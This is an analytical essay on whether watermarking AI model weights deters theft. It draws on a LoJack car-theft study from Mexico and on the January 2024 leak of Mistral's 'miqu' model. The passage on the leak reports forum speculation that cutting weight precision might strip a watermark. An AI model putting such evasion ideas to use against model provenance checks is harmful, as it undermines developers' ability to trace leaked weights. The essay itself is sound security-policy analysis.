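Ford put LoJack in some new models in some Mexican states but not in others, and the list of models was public, so thieves knew which cars had the device. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) compared theft rates using records from an association of insurers. Its members held over 80% of the car insurance market, according to the paper's online appendix.

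The risk of theft for the equipped cars fell by 48% in the states where the system operated. However, thefts equal to 18% of this reduction moved to other states, where thieves stole more cars of the same models without trackers. For every 100 thefts expected in the covered states, there were 48 fewer there but about 9 more elsewhere, a net fall of 39. The 18% includes only thefts of the same models in other states, so any shift to different cars would be additional.

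Announcing exactly which cars had trackers thus deterred many thefts, and most of the thefts it prevented did not reappear as thefts of the same models elsewhere. But Gonzalez-Navarro concluded in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, an earlier version of the research, that LoJack harms owners of unprotected cars if thieves can tell which cars have it. In the United States, where thieves couldn't tell, LoJack had protected those owners.

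These results suggest that an individual AI developer gains more by announcing which of its models are marked, while the industry may do better if thieves know that marks are common but not which models have them. An outside body could publish the share of developers that use marks without naming them. With the running example's figures, this would deter the thief only if at least five in six developers used marks, but a smaller share would be enough if the mark were more reliable.

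The displacement figure is hard to apply to model weights. Car thieves had many similar cars to choose from, but only a few companies train the most capable models. A thief who wants the best one may find no substitute at another company, which would reduce displacement between companies. But the thief could look for an unmarked copy inside the same company, just as thieves in Mexico targeted the same Ford models in states without coverage.

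The most important difference between car theft and model theft is that a car thief can usually sell an unprotected car for as much as a protected one, while an intelligence service that can keep a stolen model private has little need to look for an unmarked one. Car trackers are therefore better evidence about thieves who want to sell a stolen model than about those who want to keep it private.

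### The Mistral leak

The leak of Mistral's watermarked model in January 2024 is weak evidence about deterrence, because the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, mentioned the watermark only after the leak.

The files appeared on Hugging Face around 28 January, and an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link to them the same day. According to VentureBeat, people soon noticed that the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and guessed that its name, "miqu", stood for "Mistral quantized". They didn't need the watermark to have a good idea of where the model came from before Mensch confirmed it a few days later. A mark could still have helped Mistral work out which customer had received the copy.

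Mensch said the leaked model was an old one that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers, and that the company had distributed it "quite openly". The leaker may therefore have thought that sharing it was a minor offence. Somebody who steals a company's newest model would expect a stronger reaction.

The leaked files stored the weights at reduced precision, and within days other people had converted them back to a higher-precision format, which makes a model easier to train further. In the discussion under Mensch's request for credit, *Might consider attribution* on Hugging Face, one user asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by reducing the precision. Another replied that Mistral had itself given partners a reduced-precision version, in which case the mark would presumably have been designed to survive that step. Nobody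 identifiable as a Mistral employee answered.

Mistral kept the method secret, and doesn't appear to have disclosed whether each customer's copy had a different mark or whether anybody read the mark from the posted files. It is also unclear whether the mark survived the users' conversions and whether the leaker faced any penalty.

We also don't know whether customers had heard about the watermark before the leak. If they hadn't, it could not have deterred the leaker. If they had, it failed to deter one person, but we can't tell how many others it deterred. Mensch may even have been bluffing, since nobody outside the company is known to have checked his claim. But a company that gives early copies to several customers has an obvious reason to use a real watermark.

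The public response may have shaped later leakers' expectations more than the watermark did. Most commenters on Hugging Face thanked Mistral, joked about the leak or asked the company to release the higher-precision original too. One called the model stolen and criticised the others for feeling entitled to it, and several mocked that commenter. A potential leaker who read the thread would have learned that Mistral marked at least some of its models, and that its chief executive had responded to a leak by asking for credit.
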